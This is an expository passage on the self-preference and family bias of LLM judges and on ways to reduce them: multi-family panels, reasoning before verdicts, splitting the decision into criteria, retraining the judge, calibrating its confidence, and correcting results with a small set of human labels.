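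A panel of judges from several model families reduces family preference but does not reduce the preferences the judges share. In the earlier example, people choose a model's text 50% of the time, unrelated judges 60% and a related judge 72%. On a panel of four, four generators each have one related judge, and a fifth generator has none.

| Generator | People | Full panel | Panel without the generator's relative |
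|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first four | 50% | 63% | 60% |
| The fifth | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The full panel divides the 12-point family preference by four, which gives each of the first four generators a three-point advantage over the fifth. Leaving out related judges removes that advantage. The 10-point preference for machine-written text remains in both panels, and a hundred more unrelated judges would still choose it 60% of the time. Errors that judges share also limit how much independent evidence a large panel provides, as Kohli's count of effective votes shows.

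Koyama and colleagues tested Pomms, a panel for judging image captions that combines scores from GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B, Eagle2-9B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and DeepSeek-VL2. They chose the weights using about 26,000 captions that people had rated. On the standardized scale from their main study, InternVL scored its own captions 3.03, while the panel scored them 0.34. GPT-4o scored its own captions 1.08, and the panel scored them 0.23.

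A reduction like this is almost inevitable because the scale measures how far a judge's scores are from the other judges' scores, and an average of several judges will usually be close to the rest. The researchers also picked this version of the panel because it had the least remaining self-preference, so the result may look a little better than it would on new data.

The effect on accuracy was mixed. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with human rankings, the panel scored 56.4 on one set of captions and GPT-4o alone scored 56.1. On another set, the panel scored 59.0 and GPT-4o scored 61.5. A smaller panel of GPT-4o, InternVL and Eagle2 beat GPT-4o on both sets, with 56.6 and 62.7, but kept slightly more self-preference than the larger panel. The larger panel needs five models to score every caption, and choosing the weights took far more human labels than most evaluators have.

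### Changing how the judge decides

Asking a judge to reason before its verdict is easier, but the evidence that it reduces favoritism is inconsistent. Chen, Wei and colleagues found a larger improvement in mathematics and code than on factual questions. But the judges that reasoned at length were different models, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, so reasoning may not explain all of the improvement. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with another model's wrong answers for comparison. They found that reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases but tended to increase it for Qwen judges and on factual questions. Yang and colleagues also found that asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes raised self-preference slightly.

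These findings are compatible, since reasoning can reduce a judge's mistakes without removing its favoritism. Reasoning is a good way to improve accuracy on problems with a checkable answer, although every verdict then requires a longer response. Evaluators should not rely on it to remove family preference.

Chen, Wei and colleagues also suggest judging each task with the model that performs best on that kind of task, because good generators tend to be good judges. This can raise accuracy, but the best model is often one of the candidates, so the evaluator would have to choose between the most capable judge and one unrelated to the candidates.

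To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues propose breaking the judge's decision into parts. The judge chooses the better response on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the response that wins at least three of the five wins overall. They hoped this would keep one familiar feature of style from deciding the outcome. In four judges with strong self-preference, they report that the method reduced it by an average of 31.5%, with no noticeable loss in the ability to identify clearly better answers.

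Most of that reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. Self-preference in the other three judges must have fallen by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. The researchers did not report results for judges that disfavor their own answers, which might need a correction in the other direction. The method is worth trying because it needs no training and only a somewhat longer response, but the evaluator should measure the bias again afterward.

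Retraining the judge is a stronger option for developers who can do it. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs in which the worse response had a tempting but irrelevant feature. The share of correct verdicts that changed on JudgeBiasBench fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. Similar training without those pairs lowered it to 20.7%, so the pairs account for about ten of the 16 points. The judge trained with them was 0.7 to 3.7 points less accurate on four general benchmarks than the judge trained without them.

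The trained judge may have overcorrected. It was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the altered ones. In most of the altered pairs, the irrelevant feature appeared in the worse response, so a judge could gain accuracy by treating confident language or neat formatting as a sign of a bad answer. A fair test would also add the feature to the better response. Training could also create a new family bias, because GPT-4o wrote the additional bad responses for most of the features, and a judge trained to reject them might learn to mark down GPT-4o's style.

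### Calibrating confidence

Calibration makes a judge's stated confidence match how often it is right. If a calibrated judge gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence, about 90 should be correct. An evaluator can then accept the confident verdicts and have people review the rest.

In *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025) calibrated GPT-4o as a judge of generated images. They asked it the same question in several wordings and used a few human-labeled pairs to learn which wordings worked best for which kinds of image. With ten wordings and 20 labeled pairs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.1 percentage points, compared with 14.2 for a simple average of the ten wordings and 26.0 for one wording picked at random.

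Accuracy also rose, but mostly because of the averaging. The judge was right 66.7% of the time with a random wording, 80.4% with the simple average and 82.0% with the full method. The number of labels hardly mattered, since the gap was 9.2 points with five labeled pairs and 8.8 with 50. The main drawback is having to ask the judge ten times for every comparison.

A judge can be well calibrated overall and still favor related models. Suppose a judge is 80% confident in each of 200 verdicts. It prefers a related model's output in 100 of them and is right 70 times. In the other 100, it prefers an unrelated model's output and is right 90 times. Its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence, yet it overrates the related model. An evaluator should therefore check calibration separately for each generator. Sending uncertain cases to people won't catch this bias, because the judge is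 equally confident in both groups.

### Adjusting the result with human labels

A small set of human labels can correct both family and shared preferences in the final result, provided that the people don't share them. The evaluator has the judge score everything, has people label a random part of it, and uses the difference between them as a correction. With $\bar J$ for the judge's average and $\bar H$ for people's average, the adjusted estimate is

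$$\bar J_{\text{all}}+\left(\bar H_{\text{labeled}}-\bar J_{\text{labeled}}\right).$$

Suppose a judge prefers model A to model B in 62% of 10,000 pairs. People label 400 of those pairs and prefer A in 54% of them, while the judge prefers A in 61% of the same 400. Subtracting this 7-point difference from 62% gives an adjusted estimate of 55%, and the correction doesn't require knowing what caused the bias.

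The precision of the adjusted estimate depends on how often the judge and people agree on individual pairs. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 points, the same as with about 950 human labels and no judge. If they disagree on 25%, it is about 2.5 points, the same as with the 400 human labels alone. Many judges in recent studies disagree with people at least that often. At 25% disagreement, giving the judge's scores about half weight would lower the standard error to about 2.2 points, a modest gain from 10,000 judgments.

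Each comparison also needs its own correction, since a judge may overrate one generator and underrate another. If the evaluator splits 400 labels equally among eight comparisons, each gets 50, and if the judge disagrees with 25% of the labels, the standard error of each correction is about seven percentage points. It is then better to concentrate the labels on the few comparisons that will decide which model to use, and to choose the pairs within each at random.
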